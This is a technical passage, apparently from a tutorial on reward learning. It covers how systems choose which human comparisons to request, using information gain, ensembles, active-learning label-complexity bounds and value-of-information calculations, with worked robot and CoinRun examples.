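The variance of the answer and the first term are the same for both pairs, so a rule that relies on either could just as well show the person two clips of a character standing still. A rule based on information gain picks the second pair. By Bayes' rule, an answer about the first pair leaves the candidates at 50% each, while an answer about the second moves them to 95% and 5%. The second answer therefore reduces the entropy of the system's beliefs about the reward from 1 bit to 0.29, matching the 0.71 in the table.

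Counting votes may not help with the first pair either. Trained networks almost never give two clips exactly the same reward, so one network may give a clip a 50.1% chance of being preferred and the other 49.9%, and the vote splits evenly even though they nearly agree. Volume removal has a similar weakness if it allows for noisy answers by multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the answer, instead of eliminating candidates outright. Either answer about the first pair then halves every candidate's weight, which leaves their relative weights unchanged, but the pair still looks like a perfect cut because half of the total weight is removed.

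The variance of the predicted probabilities does distinguish the two pairs, with values of 0 and about 0.20. But variance doesn't track information gain well when candidates are nearly certain. Two candidates that predict 40% and 60% have the same variance as two that predict 79% and 99%, but the information gain is about 0.03 bits for the first two and 0.09 for the second. The gain is larger for the second two because the candidate that predicts 99% loses nearly all its weight if the person gives the answer it considered 1% likely.

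In practice, a system estimates the formula's value from a sample of candidate reward models. Zhou and Biyik's systems chose from a pool of 150,000 pairs and estimated the gain from 100 sampled reward models, or from five when the method had to train each one separately. A candidate missing from the sample contributes nothing to the predicted disagreement.

### How much selection saves

Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of representing uncertainty about a reward on 12 simulated control tasks, with 8 answers to start from and 60 more to request. The computer-generated answers were wrong about 5–15% of the time. The table shows how much each method gained by choosing its questions for information gain instead of at random. The measure is how well the model predicted held-out answers, averaged over the whole run and normalised.

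| Method | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around one trained network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the network's last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF (a bell curve over 200 numbers that control the network) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

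Three of the five methods clearly improved, and two did not. Zhou and Biyik also tried choosing questions by disagreement and by plain entropy, which is the first term of the formula alone. Information gain was the only criterion under which all five methods did at least roughly as well as with random questioning.

PreferenceEKF, the paper's own method, was 0.05 ahead of the ensemble when both used chosen questions. Choosing questions had added only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's result, so with random questions it was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. Part of that lead existed before the first question. Still, on these tasks a better model of the reward helped more than a better choice of questions.

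Park and Collins (2026) found a larger saving in a simulation from September 2026, described in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They studied assistive robots such as exoskeletons, where a person has to physically try each setting before comparing it with the previous one. They simulated 30 users whose preferences depended on eight measured outcomes, and counted how many questions it took for the learned reward to mispredict only 10% of new comparisons. They call information gain "mutual information".

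| Selection rule | Queries to reach 10% error | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Their own rule, boundary lookahead, first collects a set of settings the robot could try where the person's preference is still unclear. For each possible question, it simulates the likely results, updates the models, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain across the whole set. It then asks the question expected to reduce that uncertainty the most. The rule therefore favors questions whose answers would help with many other comparisons over those that would settle only the pair in front of the person.

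These totals depend heavily on how fine a distinction the designers need. On comparisons where the two outcomes differed by at least 8% of the full reward scale, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 questions. The comparison between the rules also puts mutual information at some disadvantage, because it had to treat the robot's best guess about each setting's outcome as correct, while boundary lookahead allowed for the guess being wrong.

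Mutual information lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random selection. It also did worse than random selection on the easiest comparisons. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to choose cases from regions where the data provide little information and many extrapolations compete. Spaces with many dimensions contain many such regions.

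Candidate rewards differ where there is little data. Asking about those situations is useful if the system will encounter them, but information gain counts all uncertainty about the reward equally, including uncertainty about situations that will never arise. A question about CoinRun levels without gravity might separate dozens of candidates and still be useless to an agent that will never play one. Asking only about situations the agent is likely to meet avoids some of these useless questions. A better method still is to choose questions by how much the answers would affect the system's decisions.

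### When the candidates agree and are wrong

All of these rules treat agreement among candidates as a sign that there is nothing to ask, which is a mistake if the candidates share the same error. Suppose all sixteen networks in an HSBC sample have learned "move right" from ordinary CoinRun levels. All sixteen will score the clip that runs past the coin higher, so the pair will score 0 and HSBC will reject the one question that would have exposed the error. Collecting more answers won't help, because the system will keep asking about other pairs.

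Networks trained the same way on the same data are prone to this, and a panel of similar AI judges would be too. Deliberately diverse candidates reduce the risk. When some of HSBC's sampled networks fail to fit the answers, it replaces them with slightly altered copies of those that do, which may increase the risk. Designers can also create a blind spot by limiting what the candidates can represent. When Park and Collins left out an outcome that mattered to their simulated users, prediction error rose sharply, while adding irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. All the candidates used the same list of outcomes, so comparing them could not reveal that one was missing. A reward model limited to weighted sums had a similar problem, and its error never fell to 10%, even with questions chosen by boundary lookahead.

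A limit of this second kind shows up as a learning curve that flattens too early. An error that all candidates share is harder to notice, because the system's uncertainty falls as it should and its predictions on the cases it selected may look good. The error shows up only when a person contradicts a unanimous prediction, so somebody has to ask about cases where the candidates agree. Designers can reserve part of the budget for random audit queries, drawn from the situations expected in use whether or not the candidates disagree.

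Audits catch common errors much more easily than rare ones. If the candidates are unanimously wrong on 2% of cases, 50 audit queries have a 64% chance of including at least one such case, and it takes about 150 to raise the chance to 95%. Someone who answers correctly 95% of the time will contradict even a perfect system seven or eight times in 150 questions, so designers should repeat the contradicted questions before concluding that the candidates are wrong. Random audits also can't find errors that occur only outside the pool they sample. If every stored level has the coin at the right-hand end, auditing those levels won't reveal errors that appear only when the coin is elsewhere.

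### When the candidates differ by accident

Disagreement can also be an accident of training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward heads on one frozen language model, with the same settings and the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. The heads gave the same chatbot answers different scores. On four sets of test questions, the variance of the scores for a single answer ranged from 3 to 14. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to limited data and randomness in training, but they regard the disagreement as meaningful because the heads also differed in how much higher they scored a good answer than a bad one. That could not happen if each head had only added a constant to its scores.

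That check doesn't rule out another harmless explanation, a difference in scale. If one head's scores were twice another's, its gap between the good and bad answers would also be twice as large, yet both heads would always prefer the same answer. To find out whether the heads are rivals in the way that matters for a query, one would have to count how often they rank two answers differently.

Even a real difference in ranking may not be worth asking a person about. Random variation in training most easily reverses a ranking when two options are nearly equal, and people also find those pairs hard to judge. In Park and Collins's simulation, users gave the wrong answer 24% of the time when two outcomes differed by 2% of the reward scale, and 0.23% of the time when they differed by 8%. An answer that is wrong 24% of the time provides at most about 0.2 bits of information.

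Two simple checks can reveal this problem. Designers can retrain the ensemble from new random starting values and see whether it disagrees about the same cases. If the disputed cases change each time, they probably reflect the training run more than any gap in the data. Designers can also ask the person the same question twice. Frequent reversals suggest that the system is selecting near-ties.

The more general test is a comparison with random selection. In a pilot, designers train two copies of the system with equal numbers of answers, one with chosen questions and one with random ones, and test both on a separate random sample of cases. Accuracy on the chosen questions would be misleading because they aren't representative. If the chosen questions bring no improvement, as with dropout in Zhou and Biyik's tests, the system's disagreement is not a useful guide to which questions to ask. Results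 for easy and hard cases are worth reporting separately. In Park and Collins's simulation, mutual information needed about 40% fewer questions than random selection overall, but its results were poorer on the easiest comparisons.

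## How many answers are needed?

Choosing questions well can cut the number a system needs to ask from a thousand to ten on some problems, but makes almost no difference on others. Active learning theory explains this variation in terms of label complexity, the number of answers a system needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) judges active learning algorithms mainly by this number. Label complexity doesn't count unlabelled cases, which a system can usually collect easily.

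Suppose N candidates remain, one of them is right, and the person always answers truthfully. There are 2ᵏ possible sequences of k yes-or-no answers, so k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ candidates. The system therefore needs at least log₂ N questions in the worst case, rounded up, which is 7 for a hundred candidates and 20 for a million. That many are enough if it can always find a question that splits the remaining candidates in half. But if every available question singles out one candidate, each "no" eliminates only that candidate, and a million candidates could take 999,999 questions.

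### A threshold and an interval

Suppose a delivery robot has to learn how close it may pass to a person. Distances are scaled from 0 to 1, every distance above some unknown threshold is acceptable, and the robot will encounter all distances equally often. If its estimate of the threshold is off by 0.001, it misjudges one case in a thousand.

A robot that picks its own questions can use binary search, asking about the middle of the remaining range so that each answer halves it. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten answers leave a range narrower than 0.001. A robot that gets answers about random distances needs roughly 1,000, because only answers close to the threshold help to locate it and these are rare. (It needs about 3,000 to be 95% sure of an answer within 0.001 of the threshold on a given side.) To reduce the error to 0.0001, binary search needs four more questions, while random sampling needs ten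 times as many as before. In general, for a permitted error ε, the number of questions grows like ln(1/ε) with binary search and like 1/ε with random sampling.

Now suppose the person objects only to a certain range of speeds, perhaps because the motor whines there. Finding both ends of that range can take far more than twice as many questions as finding a single threshold. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 points along the scale and 1,000 candidates, each marking a different single point as bad. A "no" at one point rules out only one candidate, so the robot may need 999 questions. At an error of 0.001, choosing the questions therefore doesn't let the robot ask exponentially fewer than it would at random.

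The robot needs nearly all of those questions to find the first bad speed. It can then find the ends of the bad range with two binary searches. If the range is at least 0.1 wide, ten evenly spaced questions are sure to hit it, and eight more for each end bring the total error below 0.001, which makes 26 questions in all. If the designer can supply one bad example at the start, the robot can skip the first ten.

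Most problems of interest resemble the interval more than the threshold. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, credit this finding to a 2005 paper by Dasgupta and introduce the star number, which separates the two kinds. The star number is the size of the largest set of cases for which some candidate has, for each case, a rival that differs from it on that case and on no other case in the set. For thresholds it is 2, because only the nearest case on either side of the threshold can change its label alone. For intervals it is infinite, because a tiny interval can pick out any single case. When a system selects truthful answers from a fixed pool, the number of answers it needs in the worst case grows like ln(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and at least like 1/ε if it is infinite.

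Hanneke (2012) proves in *Activized Learning* that, without noise, any passive learning method for a very broad range of candidate sets can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, for any nontrivial target. This only appears to contradict the worst-case result above, because a worst-case analysis lets the bad range get narrower as the permitted error shrinks. Any particular bad range has a fixed width, so finding it takes a fixed number of questions, and the savings come afterwards. But the robot doesn't know that width, so after a hundred "no" answers it can't tell whether the bad range is very narrow or doesn't exist.

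### Asking only where the candidates disagree

Binary search works when the candidates lie in a line. A scheme by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, known as CAL from their initials, works for any set of candidates as long as one of them is right and the answers are truthful. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, describe it as a procedure for cases that arrive one at a time:

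1. Take the next unlabelled case.
2. If all surviving candidates give it the same verdict, record that verdict without asking.
3. If at least two survivors disagree, ask the person and discard every candidate that the answer contradicts.

The cases that would trigger a question make up the disagreement region, which shrinks as answers rule out candidates. The system can test whether a new case is in this region without listing the candidates. It tries to fit one candidate to all the labels so far plus a "yes" for the new case, and another to the same labels plus a "no". If one of these attempts fails, the other verdict must be correct.

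CAL requests a label for each disputed case as it arrives, whereas binary search picks the midpoint of the disputed range. For the robot's threshold, CAL needs only a few more labels than binary search. If the threshold is at 0.5 and 1,000 random distances arrive, CAL requests about 14 labels on average and infers the rest. It finishes with the same accuracy as a system that received all 1,000 labels.

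How well this works elsewhere depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the surviving candidates get better. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures this. Take the right candidate and every candidate that differs from it on at most a share r of cases. Each of these is nearly right, but they may be wrong in different places, so together they can dispute much more than r. Then

θ = the largest value, for any r ≥ ε, of (share of cases that these candidates dispute) / r.

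For a threshold at t, the candidates within r are the thresholds between t − r and t + r. They disagree on an interval of width 2r, so the ratio is 2 at every r and θ = 2.

For intervals, suppose no speed is bad. Then every interval of width r is within r of the truth, and together they cover the whole scale. The ratio is 1/r, so θ is 1/ε, or 1,000 at an error of 0.001. If the bad range has a width of 0.2, θ is only 5.

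Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni's analysis implies that, without noise, the number of answers is at most about

θ × d × log²(1/ε),

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals, and higher for richer sets of candidates.

A rough argument explains these terms. After n cases, the surviving candidates typically differ from the right one on about d/n of cases. They disagree with one another on at most θ times that share, so the chance that the next case triggers a question is about θd/n. Summing these chances over m cases gives an expected number of questions of about θd ln m. Since roughly d/ε cases are enough for an error of ε, this number grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

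### When some answers are wrong

CAL discards a candidate after one contradiction, which is too risky once some answers are wrong. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) introduced a more cautious version, A² (for "agnostic active"). It is agnostic because it assumes nothing about why answers and candidates disagree. The person may have made a mistake, or none of the candidates may match what the person wants.

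A² draws a random batch of cases from the disagreement region, asks about them, and calculates a range of plausible error rates for each candidate. It discards a candidate only if its lowest plausible error rate is above another candidate's highest. It starts a new round once the disagreement region has shrunk by half, so there are at most about log₂(1/ε) rounds. The method of Dasgupta and colleagues gets a similar guarantee from CAL's two-fit test. It asks about a case unless one fit has clearly more errors than the other. Its bound grows in proportion to θ, whereas the earlier bound for A² grew with θ².

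Let ν be the error rate of the best available candidate, measured against the answers people give. The aim is now to find a candidate whose error is at most ν + ε. The bound becomes

θ × d × [log²(1/ε) + (ν/ε)²].

The first term in the brackets comes from narrowing down the candidates, as before. The second comes from using unreliable answers to tell nearly equal candidates apart, and it soon becomes the larger term as ε shrinks. If the best candidate has an error of 10%, the second term rises from 100 at ε = 1% to 10,000 at ε = 0.1%, while the number of halvings rises from about 7 to 10.

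No selection rule can avoid the second term in every situation. Kääriäinen proved that for any ν between 0 and ½ there are situations in which every active learner needs on the order of (ν/ε)² answers. To see why, suppose candidates A and B agree, correctly, on 80% of cases, and people side with A 52.5% of the time on the other 20%. A's error rate is then 0.2 × 47.5% = 9.5% and B's is 10.5%, so choosing A over B lowers the error rate by only one percentage point.

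A good selection rule asks only about the disputed fifth of cases. Each answer there is close to a coin flip, so it takes about 1,100 answers before the majority favours A with 95% probability. Random questions would take about 5,400, because four out of five would be wasted. The disputed cases are all equally uninformative, so choosing among them can't reduce the number further.

Selection still saved four in five questions here, and Hanneke (2025) proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that a similar kind of saving is always possible. For every set of candidates, the leading term of the best achievable label complexity is smaller than that of passive learning by a factor proportional to ν. Earlier general bounds had an extra factor such as θ in that term, which could cancel the gain. Hanneke and Yang had already found that, under one common model of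 noise, all candidate sets with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels when the noise is high, so the contrast between thresholds and intervals largely disappears.

Wrong answers add far fewer questions when they are equally likely on every question than when they are concentrated around the threshold. If the person judging the robot's distances is wrong 10% of the time whatever the question, the robot can ask each of its ten questions seven times and follow the majority. If the errors are independent, these 70 answers locate the threshold with about 97% probability. Dasgupta and colleagues saw the same difference when they used their method to find a threshold in 10,000 simulated cases. The number of questions was exponentially smaller than the number of cases when errors were spread evenly, but only polynomially smaller when they were concentrated around the threshold.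 When the method had to find an interval covering a fifth of the scale instead of a threshold, with 10% of answers wrong, one run asked for 2,141 labels.

Human errors are likely to be concentrated on near-ties, which people find hard to judge, and Balcan and colleagues note that active learners seek out exactly these cases. A learner can avoid this problem by leaving them undecided. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the learner decline to classify a case, which it does only where the two answers are almost equally likely, and this restores the exponential saving. For a learned reward, the equivalent would be to treat two nearly equal options as tied.

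### Choosing between trained heads

The problem is simpler in DivDis because training has already reduced the candidates to a few heads, and the system only has to pick the best one. Lee and colleagues prove that a certain number of random labels is enough. That number depends on the number of heads N, the difference Δ in error rate between the best and second-best heads, and the acceptable probability δ of picking the wrong head.

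On m random labelled images, a head's measured error will differ somewhat from its true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, says that the two differ by more than Δ/2 with probability at most

2 e^(−mΔ²/2).

If no head's measured error is off by that much, the best head also comes first on the sample. The probability that at least one of the N heads is off is at most N times the expression above. Setting 2N e^(−mΔ²/2) equal to δ and solving for m gives

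m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ².

With δ = 0.05, this comes to the following numbers of labels.

| Gap in error rate (Δ) | 2 heads | 20 heads | 200 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 877 | 1,337 | 1,798 |
| 0.3 | 98 | 149 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 | 18 |

Going from 2 heads to 200 only doubles the number of answers needed, because the number of heads, N, appears inside a logarithm. Reducing the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 multiplies it by nine. These numbers of answers are sufficient, and often more than necessary. For example, with two heads and a gap of 1, one head is always right and the other always wrong, so a single truthful label would show which is right.

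Asking only about images on which the heads disagree widens the gap. Suppose two heads disagree on 30% of images and the better head is right on all of those. The gap is 0.3 over all images, because the heads make the same mistakes on the rest. It rises to 1 among the disputed images, which lowers the bound from 98 labels to 9. In general, if the heads disagree on a share q of the images, the gap among those images is Δ/q and the bound is multiplied by q².

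The smaller bound holds if the system draws its questions at random from the disputed images, but DivDis asks about the images with the largest total difference between heads. These may be unusual. Suppose the better head is right on 80% of disputed images, but those with the largest differences are all night-time photographs, on which the other head is right. DivDis would then choose the wrong head. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply here because the top-ranked images aren't a random sample. Balcan and colleagues raise the same problem for active learning with noise in general, where a candidate can do badly on the cases the system asks about and still be the best overall.

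Random draws from the disputed cases avoid this, but they use some questions on less extreme cases. The vast majority of work on active learning with noise follows CAL in sampling uniformly from the disagreement region, according to *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). DivDis did well in practice with 16 labels or fewer, but with two heads and 16 random labels, the bound guarantees the right choice with 95% probability only if the gap is at least 0.74.

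### Comparisons as labels

The results so far are about classifiers, and they carry over to rewards most directly when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses this form for robots. The reward of a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions, is w · φ. Here φ is a list of the trajectory's features, w is a list of unknown weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. A person who answers truthfully prefers trajectory A to trajectory B if

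w · φ(A) > w · φ(B), or equivalently w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0.

The second form describes a classification problem. Each pair of trajectories becomes one point, the difference between their features. The weights define a flat boundary through the origin that divides the space into two halfspaces, and the person's answer labels the point by the halfspace it is in. Learning the reward from comparisons therefore means learning a halfspace from labels.

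In CoinRun, let the features be the number of coins collected and the distance moved right. Trajectory A takes the coin and stops after 5 units, and trajectory B misses the coin and runs 10 units. The difference is (1, −5), so a preference for A means a coin is worth more than 5 units of distance. The next question can offer a coin against 10 units, and the one after that can use 7 or 20, depending on the answer. If both weights are positive, only their ratio matters for these choices, and the system can find it by binary search.

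With three or more features, the number of answers needed depends heavily on whether the system can create its own questions. A halfspace through the origin in three dimensions can behave like a straight line drawn anywhere on a plane. If the points of a pool lie along a convex curve, a straight line can cut off any one of them, as in the hard interval problem. Wang and Dughmi show that learning such lines takes on the order of 1/ε labels from a fixed pool in the worst case, but only on the order of ln(1/ε) if the system may ask about any point on the plane. A system that can simulate new trajectories could therefore learn from far fewer comparisons than one that must choose from an archive of clips.

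Whether people can answer such questions is another matter. Balcan and colleagues point out that hired annotators have trouble labelling synthetic examples. Some of the advantage also disappears once answers are noisy. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives a method for data with a bell-curve distribution that needs about

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d × (a power of log(1/ε))

questions of its own making, where p is the share of cases with the rarer answer. It guarantees an error within a constant factor of the best possible, plus ε. The first term is the cost of finding the first example of the rarer answer, as with the robot's bad speeds. Without noise, the system could avoid it by asking about extremely distant points, but even an exponentially small amount of noise would make those answers useless.

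Comparisons cannot reveal everything about a reward, however many a person answers. Each answer depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards, so anything added equally to both cancels. For a chatbot, this includes any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons between replies can therefore show which reply is best, but not whether any of them is acceptable. Designers can partly address this by including the null action, the one they have designated as doing nothing, among the options. The answers then show whether the person ranks each option above or below doing nothing.

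Truthful comparisons between outcomes that are sure to happen reveal only the order of their rewards. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for three outcomes produce the same answers as rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The difference matters when an agent has to choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the other two. These options are equally good under the first set of rewards, but the gamble is much better under the second. The system would have to ask about gambles to learn which set is right. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, they make more mistakes when the rewards are closer, so the frequency of mistakes also helps reveal the size of the difference. But the system then has to separate small differences in reward from carelessness.

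Finally, comparisons can't separate features that always vary together in the pairs shown, just as the original CoinRun levels couldn't separate the coin from its location.

### Results for preference learning

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) bounds the number of answers needed in a setting modelled on chatbots. In each round the system receives a context, such as a prompt, and chooses two actions, such as two replies. It may then ask a person which is better. The reward is again a weighted sum of d known features, and g is the smallest nonzero difference in reward, across all contexts, between the best action and any other. The paper's algorithm, APPO, needs about d²/g² answers, ignoring logarithmic factors.

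APPO asks only when it has learned too little about the direction of the feature difference v between the two actions. It keeps a matrix Σ that adds up the feature differences from all previous questions, and it asks if

√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) > Γ.

The left-hand side is large if earlier questions varied other features, and it falls with each question similar to the present one. A standard argument shows that it can exceed Γ only about d/Γ² times. Ji, He and Gu set Γ to roughly g/√d, so that the remaining uncertainty is too small to hide a difference of g. The system then asks about d × d/g² = d²/g² questions, however many rounds follow, whereas with Γ = 0 it would ask in every round.

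For 20 features and a smallest difference of 0.1, the formula gives 40,000 answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It is more useful for showing how the number of answers grows than for estimating the total. Doubling the number of features or halving the smallest difference quadruples the number of answers.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designers know. It also requires that the features and weights are bounded, and that the probability of each answer rises with the difference in reward along a known curve that is nowhere too flat. The difference g must be positive, and choosing Γ requires some idea of how large g is.

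The practical version of the method, ADPO, drops most of this. It fine-tunes a language model directly on comparisons, and where the model's prediction is already confident, it uses that prediction in place of a person's answer. CAL does something similar with cases on which all survivors agree, but its inferred labels are guaranteed to be correct under its assumptions, a guarantee ADPO lacks. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, ADPO used about half as many human preferences as the standard method, a useful saving but far from an exponential one, and scored 0.35% higher on a collection of benchmarks.

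Other results keep the assumption about the true reward but change the setting. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) studies answers whose probabilities follow the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. In one example, binary search with repeated questions finds the approximate middle of the curve, and then a constant number of further labels is enough. This takes exponentially fewer labels than random sampling. The proof assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent, which may not hold for a person who remembers their earlier answers.

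*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) goes beyond single actions to whole trajectories, where each action affects the situations that follow. Its guarantees rely on a subroutine for the underlying reinforcement learning problem. An improved version of the algorithm uses statistical experimental design to pick informative pairs of trajectories and collects them in batches, so several people can answer at the same time.

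Of the methods in this section, only the agnostic ones keep a guarantee when the true reward isn't among the candidates, and that guarantee is weak. Suppose a person wants the coin, but the only candidates are "move right" and "reach the end wall", which mispredict the person's choices in 30% and 31% of comparisons. Even though the person never makes a mistake, ν is 0.3, and with ε = 0.01 the noise term (ν/ε)² is 900. The system could use hundreds of answers to learn which of the two wrong rewards is slightly better and still mispredict 30% of the person's choices.

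## When is a question worth its price?

To decide whether to ask a question, an agent has to work out what it would do differently after an answer and how much better that would be. Knowing how many answers it needs isn't enough. For many systems, lowering the error rate by one percentage point wouldn't justify collecting 1,100 answers.

The value of information measures this. It is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now:

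value of information = Σ P(answer) × max E(payoff | answer) − max E(payoff).

Each "max" selects the action with the highest expected payoff, and the sum runs over the possible answers. A question is worth asking if this value is higher than its price, which includes the person's time and attention.

### A worked example

Suppose a household robot finds papers on a desk. Under candidate reward R1, which has probability 0.7, the papers are rubbish. Under R2, which has probability 0.3, the owner wants to keep them.

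| Action | Payoff under R1 | Payoff under R2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: throw them away | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| B: file them | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| C: stack them neatly | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the robot has to act now, it should file the papers, which has an expected payoff of 3. Throwing them away is the best action under R1, and R1 is more than twice as likely as R2, but the loss if R1 is wrong is too large.

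If the owner's answer is always right, the robot will throw the papers away 70% of the time and file them 30% of the time. It earns 10 either way. The answer raises the expected payoff from 3 to 10, so it is worth 7.

If the answer is right only 80% of the time, whichever candidate is true, the robot hears "rubbish" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. After that answer, Bayes' rule gives R1 a probability of 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90.

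| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Probability of R1 afterwards | Best action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rubbish" | 0.62 | 0.90 | A | 7.10 |
| "Keep them" | 0.38 | 0.37 | B | 6.32 |

The average is 0.62 × 7.10 + 0.38 × 6.32 = 6.8. This answer is worth 6.8 − 3 = 3.8, so the robot should ask the question if its price is below 3.8. A more careful question that made the answer certain would be worth another 3.2.

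Throwing the papers away is the best action only if R1 has a probability above 75%. An answer that is right 56.25% of the time or less can't raise the probability that far, so the robot would file the papers whatever the answer was, and the answer is worth nothing. Above that point, an answer that is right with probability q is worth 16q − 9. Stacking the papers is never the best action on average, although a robot that chose the action with the best guaranteed result would stack them.

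The value also depends on the stakes. If every payoff were a hundredth as large, the robot would be just as uncertain, but the 80% answer would be worth only 0.038. A rule such as "ask if you are less than 80% confident" would treat the two cases alike. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise such thresholds for ignoring the stakes and needing to be tuned to each task. They tested language-model agents on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Agents that weighed the value of information against the user's effort did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and up to 1.36 utility points better where asking took a lot of effort.

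### Why a free answer should not hurt

In the example, even a useless answer had a value of zero, not less. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a free answer never has negative value for an ideal Bayesian agent, and Ronald Howard had developed a theory of the value of information for decision problems in 1966. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the idea back to a proof by Savage in 1954 and an unpublished note that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) adds a neglected paper from 1931.

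An agent that ignored the answer and filed the papers would still expect 3, because its payoffs after "rubbish" and after "keep them" average out to what it expected before. Choosing the best action after each answer can only match or improve on that. In mathematical terms, as Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The question's value is zero if the same action is best after every answer, or if the agent is already certain what the answer will be.

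"Free" is a strong condition. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, point out that it rules out spending time or giving up other opportunities, as well as spending money. The proof also needs several other assumptions, some of which reward queries can violate.

Asking must not change the available actions or their payoffs. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, which uses it up. In one of Schwarz's cases, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can find out who the villain is, which would spoil the novel. Asking about someone's preferences can also change those preferences. The owner may not have cared about the papers until the robot suggested throwing them away.

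A question is worth asking only if the agent also expects to use the answer well. Skyrms imagines two people who should not expect to gain from information. One is a prisoner who knows that a worm in his brain will soon make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. The other is a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst action.

A less obvious assumption is that the agent can tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand and 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the hand's position only to three adjacent ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the observer becomes 67% confident that the position is even. Before looking, the observer is offered two bets that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, one on odd and one on even, and would rightly refuse both. After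 looking, the observer buys the losing bet every time. This happens because the observer treats the three positions as equally likely. Someone who gave 80% to the middle one would buy the winning bet. A system that interprets people's free-form answers only approximately could still have the observer's problem.

Good's proof also requires a single probability for each possibility. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. This matters for reward learning because designers can rarely defend exact starting probabilities for the candidates.

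The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that it had been done. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if she expects the chooser to take only that box and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Skyrms adds a free look inside the opaque box. An evidential decision theorist would refuse to look, because anyone who looks will then take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

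Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the payoff the agent expects under its own model of the person. Suppose the robot thinks the owner's answers are 80% reliable when they are really random. It will throw the papers away half the time and file them half the time, for an average payoff of 2, less than the 3 it would have earned without asking. Overestimating the owner's reliability can therefore make even a free question harmful, as it does here whenever the true figure is below 56.25%.

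### More bits, less value

Information gain, the usual rule for choosing a query, measures how many bits an answer provides about the reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how this rule can go wrong. An agent will face two situations, with two possible actions in each. In the first, one action has a reward of either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other has a reward of 1. In the second, each action independently has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1.

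| Question, answered truthfully | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Does the better action in the first situation pay 5 or 7? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Does one particular action in the second situation pay 2 or 3? | 0.47 bits | 0.09 |

The question about the first situation provides more than twice as many bits than the question about the second would, but the agent will choose the same action whether that action's reward is 5 or 7. In the second situation, both actions have an expected reward of 2.9. If the agent learns that one of them has a reward of 2, it can switch to the other, which raises the average to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 2.99. Bajgar and colleagues calculate that the rule that Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed in 2009 for choosing queries would lead the agent to ask about the first situation.

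*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that information gain equals the value of information for an unusual task, in which asking is free and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the truth. Maximising information gain therefore makes sense for a researcher who wants to know the reward itself, for example to understand how mice behave in a maze, but less so for an agent that has to act on it.

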